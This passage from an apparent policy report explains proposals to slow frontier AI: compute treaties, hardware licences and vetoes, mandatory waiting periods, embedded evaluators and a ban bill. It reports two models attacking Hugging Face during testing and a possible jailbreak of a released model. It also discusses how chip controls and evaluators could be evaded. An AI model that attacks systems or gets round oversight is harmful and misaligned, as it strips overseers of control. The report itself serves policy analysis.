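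Al Ramiah and colleagues would also restrict the connections between chips, although they doubt that this will work for long. Researchers at Google DeepMind have achieved comparable results when training models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. The plan adds a global register of chip production and national production quotas, partly modelled on the annual limits American officials set for controlled drugs. It leaves the FLOP ceiling to experts, who would revise it when a new model matched older ones on a broad set of tests with less compute.

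Scher and colleagues' treaty could start with today's chips, but it would need inspectors at many sites. Built-in limits would need fewer inspectors but depend on hardware that does not yet exist. Governments could start with the treaty and adopt built-in limits later. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring devices to take two to five years to develop, after which governments might no longer need to gather chips in declared facilities.

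In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a limit on running models and a cap on training of 10^27 FLOP. The training cap is a thousand times the MIRI figure and ten times the reporting threshold in President Biden's order. At the speed used above, 100,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach it. The cap is safe only if the models it allows beyond the MIRI limit are not yet dangerous.

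Aguirre's limit for running a model is 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s. This would restrain a company that wanted to run a huge number of copies together, for example to automate its research, but it would not prevent a dangerous model from running on a handful of chips.

### Why stop training and not use

The MIRI researchers focus on training because a finished model is much harder to control. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, points out that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on just a few. An unregistered cluster might well be enough to run it. The weights of the leading open models take up only about one terabyte, so a copy would also fit on a portable drive.

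A developer could not prove that it had deleted such a model, even if it had. During training, copies of the weights are spread across many chips, and the developer also saves intermediate versions. Tamper-proof logs would not be sufficient proof, because someone might still recover the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use. This would be easier for the developer than for outside spies, because the developer has the hardware. Inspectors could watch the developer destroy the known copies, much as arms inspectors watch workers cut up missiles, but they would not know whether other copies remained.

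If a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to monitor every cluster that could run it, including many below the 16-chip limit. A training ceiling avoids this only if it takes effect before anyone builds such a model. Scher and colleagues use this argument against waiting for clearer signs of danger.

The rival developers may already have waited too long to accept a ceiling. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to creating superintelligence. By November 2026, Amodei was saying that models could soon be able to build their successors. A model with that ability could develop better algorithms without another large training run, and a ceiling on training compute would not prevent anyone from running it.

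### The price and the objection from research

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, under their plan, the world would forgo the benefits of more capable AI and the United States would give up its lead. AI companies and their investors would also lose money, and inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. The paper does not estimate the size of these losses, which makes them hard to weigh against the risk.

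Governments could also abuse their new powers to watch researchers and data centres. The authors reply that the current race is more dangerous in this respect, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. To guard against abuse, they suggest keeping the legal powers narrow and sharing control over them.

Another objection is that the treaty would halt useful research. The authors agree that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative. If governments capped only compute, better algorithms would eventually let people train a dangerous model on ordinary computers. They also stress that much work could continue, including specialised AI for medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling.

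If the goal is to prevent superintelligence, some restriction is necessary. The promise to spare useful work is less convincing, because general methods often begin as specialised ones. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017 to improve machine translation. Under the treaty, officials would have had to guess whether the transformer was a harmless application or a step towards superintelligence. They would risk weakening the ceiling by banning too little or stopping useful work by banning too much.

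Whether these measures are justified depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. They argue that no other industry would be allowed to run a risk of that size. But most of those surveyed gave a lower figure, and someone who thinks the risk is much smaller could reasonably prefer a less burdensome plan. Scher and colleagues themselves say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be long enough.

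Scher and colleagues also accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign such a treaty when they wrote it. The aim has some public support. A later conference version of their paper mentions a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Their plan has six stages, beginning with joint declarations and better communication between the two governments. The ceiling would not take effect until the fourth stage. The hotline that the White House took steps to set up in September 2026 would fit among the early measures.

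## Each side can stop the other's chips

MIRI's draft treaty depends on inspectors, and the United States or China could refuse to let them in. Another group of researchers proposes building controls into the chips and dividing the keys among rival governments. A government that objected to a rival's AI programme could then shut down the rival's chips without sending anyone to the site.

The most developed version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a device attached to each AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency. They argue that states want proof that their rivals are also holding back but don't want to reveal their own AI programmes, and that no third party exists that all the major powers would trust with such access.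 The device would take that party's place. David Dalrymple, who had the original idea and co-wrote the report, imagined devices secure enough to need no supervision. He and his colleagues now think early versions would fall short of this, so inspectors would still have to visit occasionally.

### What the device does

A FlexHEG adds a small secure processor and a sealed enclosure to an AI chip. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the secure processor. The enclosure surrounds both processors and their memory. If its sensors detect an intrusion, they erase the secret keys that identify the device. They can also permanently ruin the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The sensors work separately from the secure processor so that nobody can set them off remotely.

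Suppose no training run may exceed 10^26 FLOP without approval. As in the Compute Pause Button that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, each secure processor would count operations, attach receipts to results and block any step that would exceed the limit. When one chip passes a result to another, the receiving chip's processor would check the receipt and add its own count. If a rival asks for proof, the device would issue a signed statement that the total stayed below the limit, without disclosing the exact figure, the data or the model's design.

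Other rules could require periodic safety tests during training or control what happens to a finished model. For example, the processor could encrypt the model's weights so that only approved devices could read them. This would ease the MIRI researchers' worry about copies of finished models.

The device cannot detect how people intend to use a result. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A developer might also get around a size limit by training several smaller models and combining them, though Petrie and colleagues expect this to make the system less capable.

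### Who has to sign

The rules are software, so somebody must be able to change them. Each device would store the public keys of the parties to the agreement. A public key lets the device check a party's signature but not forge it. The device would accept new rules only if enough parties had signed them.

If a change needs k signatures from n parties, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block it. With three parties, there are three possible settings:

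| Signatures needed | Refusals that block | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | No party has a veto |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | Any two parties can block the third |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | Every party has a veto |

An owner could still keep the old rules by never installing the new ones. To prevent this, each set of rules would expire after a fixed time, such as three months, and the device would then lock until the owner installed a current version.

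### Licences that run out

An operating licence is a much simpler control. It is a signed code without which the chip stops or slows down. It resembles the offline licence in Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan, but it can expire after a set time instead of a set number of operations. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. An owner could block a stop signal but could not easily forge a licence. The code can arrive on a storage drive, so even a secret data centre with no internet connection could use it.

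*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding licences to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. The chips would need certain common security features, which Nvidia's H100 appears to have.

The length of the licence determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. Suppose a bloc owns a million H100s, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. Their renewal dates are spread evenly over the licence period, and on day 0 its rival stops signing renewals. At the training speed used for the compute ceiling, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the whole stock performs 3.5 × 10^25. With 90-day licences, about 11,000 chips stop each day. On average the bloc has half its chips during those 90 days, so it can still perform

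3.5 × 10^25 × 90 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Licence length | Chips lost per day | All chips stopped | FLOP still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 11,000 | Day 90 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 30 days | 33,000 | Day 30 | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| 7 days | 143,000 | Day 7 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

If the bloc put all its remaining chips into one training run, 90-day licences would let it reach 10^27 FLOP, the cap Aguirre proposes, in about 36 days. Seven-day licences would limit it to roughly an eighth of the cap. If all the licences expired on the same date and the rival refused further renewals just after granting one, the bloc would have twice as much compute left as the table shows, then lose every chip at once.

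Short licences therefore make a stronger veto, but they also make accidental shutdowns more likely. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) recommends licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection. It also notes that if someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, no chip could ever get another licence. To prevent this, the issuers would need encrypted backups in several places.

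### Links and locations

Limiting the links between chips would leave the chips useful for smaller jobs but unsuitable for training frontier models. In a FlexHEG, the secure processor could encrypt everything leaving the chip so that only an approved set of chips could read it. The processors might also need permission to form a cluster before starting a job.

The natural place for this gate is the network card, which connects each chip to the rest of the data centre and which other manufacturers can already replace. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that encrypting all traffic on the H100's fastest links would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. That overhead looks acceptable, but choosing a bandwidth limit is harder because training can now work with far less bandwidth than before.

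A location check uses a signal's travel time to work out how far away a chip could be. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a signed proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If smugglers moved a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least about 17 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

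*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes location checks as new but, unlike established on-site inspections, not invasive. The paper also suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for checks under wider AI agreements. A location check limits a chip's use only if the chip stops working when it fails the check. Barnett recommends that governments require this of new chips. This requirement would restrain smugglers much more than governments, because chips that a state used at home to train a dangerous model would pass every check.

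### The veto as bargaining power

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how licences could support a mutual veto. Each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI compute by refusing to renew the licences for it. They don't expect anyone to use this power regularly. It is meant to give a lagging state leverage to press the leader to slow down or share its technology.

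Suppose the leader has a million chips and its rival has 250,000. If the rival refuses to renew the leader's licences and the leader retaliates in kind, both eventually have no working chips. The leader loses four times as many chips as the rival, along with its advantage. Both would prefer to avoid this, so the leader has a reason to negotiate.

The veto lowers the payoff from racing alone in the earlier tables, because a developer that does so keeps its compute only until its licences expire. Aarne and Petrie compare the veto to deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its data centres. Unlike sabotage, refusing a licence destroys nothing, and a government can reverse the decision the next day.

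A narrower veto would apply only to new kinds of training runs or large new deployments. This would spare ordinary users, but it would be harder to build because the device would have to recognise what counts as new.

The leader's reasons for agreeing are less obvious. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that such guarantees would require a leading state to give up a very significant technological advantage. In return, its rivals would have less reason to attack before it became unbeatable. How much a government values that depends on how seriously it takes the threat of attack.

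The lagging side's leverage may also disappear. Aarne and Petrie warn that agreed limits on the size of armed forces could become insufficient if states' technology and economic strength greatly diverged. The same is probably true of the veto. A state that can make its own chips could gradually leave the scheme by producing unlicensed ones, and a much weaker rival would have little to threaten it with. Aarne and Petrie expect that lagging states may therefore prefer to bargain early, while they still have military and economic power.

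### What exists so far

No government can yet stop a rival's AI chips in this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, finds that the mechanisms closest to use mostly monitor chips or support administrative enforcement. Hardware off-switches are still in research and development. The survey rates limits on links built into the chip as speculative, along with the cryptographic control shared among several parties that a mutual veto would need. It also rates remote disablement as speculative, for political reasons.

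So far, FlexHEG has produced a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. These measurements can help show what kind of work the chip is doing, but they don't stop the work. Sealed enclosures are on sale for small processors that handle encryption keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four such products held the top rating under an American security standard, and nobody had publicly broken them. An AI chip is harder to enclose because up to 1,200 watts of heat must escape without leaving a way in.

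Petrie and Aarne think that an outside team with $10 million to $100 million could develop a working FlexHEG. If it fitted easily into existing servers, deployment might take two to four years. They had hoped the devices would be ready by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data-centre construction.

Location checks are much further along. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s. An industry group that includes Nvidia used to argue that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that specialist AI chip rental companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for American government audits. The announcement came just before Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the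 company's compliance with export controls.

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026. By November, senators had included it in their version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to put it in the final bill, according to people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

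The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The department would also study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

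None of this would give China any power over American chips. Petrie and colleagues predicted that export controls and companies' fear of having their models stolen would drive the first versions of this technology, and they hoped that governments would later make it multilateral. Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act fit that prediction. To make the technology multilateral, the United States would have to let China hold part of the key that controls chips in American data centres.

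### Hidden access and tampering

A government might fear that a rival had hidden a way to spy on its chips or shut them down. This fear has some basis. Aarne and Petrie mention longstanding suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They propose that rival governments design the device together, justify every choice, and publish the design for anyone to examine.

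If the blocs could not work together, each could make its own secure processor. Both processors would run the same checks, and the device would lock if their results differed. The blocs could also make separate enclosures, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent, which seems small for an arrangement between rivals. But the second processor also gives each bloc another way to stop the chips, since either could lock the device by making its processor return a different result on purpose.

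Governments would also need to check that factories built the agreed design. Suppose inspectors take apart one finished device in every 1,000, chosen at random. If a state has slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the chance that inspectors find at least one is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent.

With 100 altered devices, the chance is only about 10 per cent. Sampling works best against the large-scale tampering that frontier training would require.

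States could also tamper with devices already in their data centres. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though nobody outside government knows what it would cost per device. The main defence is again the number of devices involved. To complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a bloc would have to free about 32,000 H100s from their restrictions without its rivals noticing. The seals could be breakable as long as they showed damage and inspectors could look at them. This defence fails when tampering with one device is enough, as it might be for someone who wants to steal a finished model.

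A single flaw that unlocked every device would be worse, because a state that found it could free its own chips and then refuse to sign any repair or renewal while its rivals remained bound. Aarne and Petrie concede that even the possibility of this could make binding rules unacceptable to major states. They think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, because if one side cheated, the other could immediately stop complying too. But relying on verification would give up much of what makes the hardware veto attractive.

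### Chips made before the scheme

A veto has no effect on chips that don't need licences. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add the device to all leading designs, and that the new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier work. The total, 3.7 to 7.9 years, is a long time if models are close to building their successors.

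Growth would make old chips a smaller part of the total. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the computing power of all Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months. At that rate, chips in use on the first day would provide a sixteenth of the total after 40 months. But as with hidden chips, their number matters more than their share. If a bloc had the computing power of a million H100s and a sixteenth of that came from unlicensed chips, it could use those chips to reach the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 11 hours and 10^26 in about 46 days.

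Governments could register old chips and fit some with new network cards or firmware. These additions are easier to remove than features built into the chip, and owners might not declare all their chips. A veto introduced soon would therefore have to start by searching for existing clusters, as the MIRI treaty would.

### A veto used for blackmail

A party whose signature everyone needs could demand concessions unrelated to safety. To limit this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current rules when the parties cannot agree on new ones. With three blocs, two could still threaten the third. If a single signature were enough for an extension, one bloc could publicly accept a stricter rule while secretly extending the old one for some of its own data centres.

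With only two blocs, a majority requires both. If either signature is enough to renew a licence, each side can renew its own and neither has a veto. If both must sign, either side can shut down all the chips. A mutual veto between the United States and China therefore creates an inherent risk of blackmail, though Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such a veto as a way to ensure that AI advances only with every major party's consent.

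Governments can reduce the damage from a refusal. A chip without a current licence could keep a small set of permanent permissions, such as working in small clusters or running models that the parties had already approved. A refusal would then halt the training of new models while hospitals and businesses kept using existing ones, which would make the threat less harmful and more credible. Petrie and Aarne warn that these permissions would be hard to write well, because nobody could fix a security flaw in them without the chip owners' cooperation.

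## Every developer must pass tests and waiting periods

A law could restrain developers without new hardware by requiring them to pass a check before each major step with a model. Amodei's outline for American legislation, published on 30 November 2026, includes such checks at every stage from the start of training to release. Common Dreams describes the outline as more detailed and more explicit about limits than proposals from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

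In June, Amodei called for regulators to treat frontier models like aircraft, testing each one and blocking or recalling any that failed, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic Üst Yöneticisi Amodei'den yapay zeka için bağlayıcı düzenleme çağrısı*. But a check at release would have come too late to prevent an incident in July, when two models, one of them unreleased, attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing them in what it thought was an isolated environment. Amodei cited the incident in September, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

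### Amodei's five principles

The law would cover companies working at or near the frontier. Mynavi News gives the fullest account of what it would require:

| Principle | When it applies | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Start of training, start of internal use, release | The company assesses the dangers and discloses serious incidents |
| Testing and audits | Training, internal use, release | A government agency or licensed outsider tests the model, and officials can block it if the risk is unacceptable |
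| Embedded evaluators | Throughout | Independent assessors get nearly the same access as employees |
| Waiting period | Before the model helps build a successor | The company waits 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides so |
| Standards that rise with capability | Training and deployment | Officials can block a model whose safeguards fall short of its capabilities |

Amodei wants these rules to be a federal minimum that states could mostly exceed. Companies that followed them would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. He welcomes voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord, but argues that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

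### How a wait limits speed

During the waiting period, nobody could use the new model to make future frontier models more capable. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. He also wants people to use the time to test the model more thoroughly and improve its safeguards.

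Anthropic's 14-day trial covers only models that advance the state of the art. Once the company judges a new model safe for internal use, staff may use it for safety and security research during the wait.

If developers need the newest model's help to build each successor, a waiting period of w days allows at most 365 ÷ w generations a year. That is about 26 generations with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days, five with 75 and four with 90. The real number would be lower because research and training also take time.

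The wait matters most if each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose the first successor takes 90 days to build, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. These figures are invented, but they show how the wait changes the pace:

| Successor | Ready with no wait | Ready with a 14-day wait | Ready with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 90 | Day 104 | Day 165 |
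| Second | Day 135 | Day 163 | Day 285 |
| Third | Day 158 | Day 200 | Day 383 |
| Fourth | Day 169 | Day 225 | Day 469 |
| Fifth | Day 174 | Day 244 | Day 549 |

Without a wait, the fifth successor arrives less than six days after the fourth, and on these assumptions any number of further generations would fit in before day 180. With a 14-day wait, that gap is about 20 days. This supports Amodei's argument for the short trial, as reported by The Straits Times, that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. But five generations would still take only eight months with a 14-day wait, compared with a year and a half with a 75-day wait.

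A waiting period also doesn't limit how much more capable each generation is than the last. A company that could build only four or five generations a year might put more chips and more new methods into each one.

### Older models keep working

The limit weakens once older models can continue the research. Suppose an older model could prepare the successor in 120 days and the newest one could do it in 60. If all research stopped for 75 days, the successor would be ready after 75 + 60 = 135 days. If the older model works through the wait, it finishes 62.5 per cent of the job by day 75, and the newest model finishes the rest in 22.5 days, on day 97.5. The wait then delays the successor by 37.5 days instead of 75.

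More generally, if the newest model does research s times as fast as the older one, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − 1/s) days,

as long as the older model cannot finish the whole job during the wait.

| Speed of newest model compared with older one | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 13 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 38 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 68 days |

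The wait therefore delays progress only a little when a new model is slightly better at research, but by nearly the full waiting period when the model is far better. This is an advantage, because Amodei most wants to slow down sudden jumps.

At present, waiting periods would probably cause only modest delays. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If so, Anthropic could still work at about half speed without any AI help during a wait. A 75-day wait would delay it by at most about 38 days per model generation, and less if it kept using older models.

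The ceiling of five generations a year also no longer applies if a developer can do its research with the model before last. It could then release a model every 37.5 days, because the model before last would have completed its 75-day wait by the time the developer finished each new one. That allows about ten generations a year, or 52 with a 14-day wait. An agency could lengthen the wait or apply it to older models too, but either change would slow down more research.

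### Evaluators inside the company

A waiting period governs what a company does with its own model on its own computers, so outsiders cannot easily see whether the company complies. To address this, Amodei's September essay proposes embedded evaluators, who would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, and would report incidents. They would also help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. He points to banking, where supervisors from the regulator sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

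The evaluators would have desks in Anthropic's office, security badges, company computers and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could speak to employees directly and publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings just for being unfavourable.

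An evaluator with this kind of access could check computing records or ask the researchers whether a new model had worked on its successor during the waiting period. An evaluator who found a violation could report it, but would need a regulator or public pressure to stop it.

Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Anthropic agreed to METR's assessment in October. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry on his blog thezvi, calls the commitments excellent but thinks neither company has fully kept them. In his view, they withhold some access to protect trade secrets. Anything they withhold could hide a breach of the waiting period, because those secrets include how they build their next models.

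### OpenAI would limit AI relative to people

A few hours after Amodei published his outline, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different set of standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They write that an AI vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it acted exactly as its makers intended. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

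Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were good enough before their models passed each capability threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, which has become harder as models have grown more capable. Amodei's waiting period ends on a set date unless the agency extends it, whereas here a developer could not proceed until it had met the standard.

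The thresholds would combine perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other evaluations. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and raising that probability to 1 in 10 lowers the perplexity to 10.

Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number, but it would make a poor gate by itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could therefore make a model much more useful for research without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, but they come from its internal code and outsiders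 cannot verify them.

The post doesn't settle who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The idea has a precedent in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that developers might agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capability, backed by a new international organisation. The 2023 post was more specific than the new one in that it also proposed an authority that could inspect and audit the most powerful projects.

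### A ban with a pause in front of it

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, and introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

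The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). At the training speed used in the earlier calculations, 10,000 H100s would reach that total in about 29 days. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and federal approval to deploy each system (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

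Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". In *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a press release in the Orlando Advocate, Casar says the bill would also immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. Under Amodei's plan, a model could begin that work after two or three months.

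The compute threshold gives the temporary pause a fairly clear boundary. The permanent ban depends on a model's abilities, which are much harder to judge, especially before training. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Someone could argue that existing chatbots already meet that definition. The bill's own wording, as Stan reports it, sets a higher bar, but officials would still have to decide which domains count and which humans to use for comparison.

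Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto the bill and has resisted much milder rules.

Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because he expects great benefits from AI, and because he thinks developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz points out that the first reason applies mainly to a pause by the United States alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. To address the first concern, the bill directs the American government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but the domestic pause would begin even if other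 countries had not agreed.

### Gates that governments already have

The European Union can already restrict the release of general-purpose AI models. Under Articles 91 to 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a model, evaluate it, and require its developer to restrict its sale, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to the news site Forkast. But a recall applies only to the European market, so an American developer could keep using the model at home, including to build its successor.

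California's SB 53 is weaker. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law requires no outside audit and gives the state no power to block a model. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with it. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says this framework has no binding rules on internal use. At the federal level, Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

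That same month, his administration used a much stronger power when it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came on 12 June, three days after the models' release, and covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Three reports attribute it to the Commerce Department: NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026), Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026), and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic also switched the models off for Americans, which the order did not require, because it saw no other way to comply. It kept its older models running.

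The order cited national security without giving details, and it used export-control law, which officials had mostly applied to chips and equipment. Anthropic believed the concern was that people could jailbreak Fable 5, or get round its safeguards, and use it to find software vulnerabilities. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company said it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and that other companies' public models could do much the same.

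Two days earlier, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. It complained that officials had not followed a fair, fact-based procedure in issuing the June order, and in his November outline Amodei also asks for clear procedures before anyone blocks a model. The order shows that the government can block a model within hours, even without a new law. It also left Anthropic's competitors free to carry on. If officials can use this power against one company without a published test that applies to the rest, rivals have little reason to slow down and may get a chance to get ahead.

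### Objections to Amodei's plan

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, considers the proposed waits "too fast" and thinks they would let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement while progress accelerated dramatically. Amodei can reply that the agency could make the wait much longer and that Anthropic may extend its own trial. The strength of the limit would then depend on whether officials were willing to hold back American companies for longer than the statute requires.

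Chinese developers would not have to wait. If the American lead is about six months, as the MIRI researchers estimated, delays of 75 days per generation would use it up during the third generation, and delays of 38 days would use it up during the fifth. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways of restraining China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

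Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case, because scientists cannot reliably determine what dangers a model may pose later. Companies might then continue as before with official approval. This is a serious problem for the tests and for the standards that rise with capability. It affects the waiting period less, because everyone must wait even if the tests find nothing wrong. Officials would still have to decide which models are capable enough to trigger the wait, and a developer might avoid it by dividing one large advance into several small ones.

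Mowshowitz also doubts that the risk assessments would be very effective. He asks who would audit them, and how a law could specify their contents to stop a company from technically complying while hiding what mattered. He suggests that embedded evaluators might be part of the answer.

The exemption for safety research may be the easiest part of Anthropic's trial to stretch. Anthropic is revising its training tasks and data to improve its models' alignment, and the same changes can make a model more capable. A strict evaluator might forbid such work during the wait, while a lenient one could allow a good deal of capability research. Removing the exemption would prevent that research, but Anthropic's safety staff would then lose their most capable assistant for the whole wait.

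Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, agrees with much of the plan but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says its lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now promises to make passing as much of his plan as possible one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

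## Competitors agree among themselves to slow down

Congress has not passed anything like Amodei's plan, and some people want AI companies to agree on limits without waiting for legislation. Amodei wants both, and wrote in September that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while legislation makes its way through, The Indian Express reports. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five state legislators who had sponsored such laws in New York, Illinois and California called on every frontier laboratory to set up a pacing framework immediately. The companies would negotiate it jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it. The legislators still want laws, but they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act.

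### From OpenAI's charter to a petition

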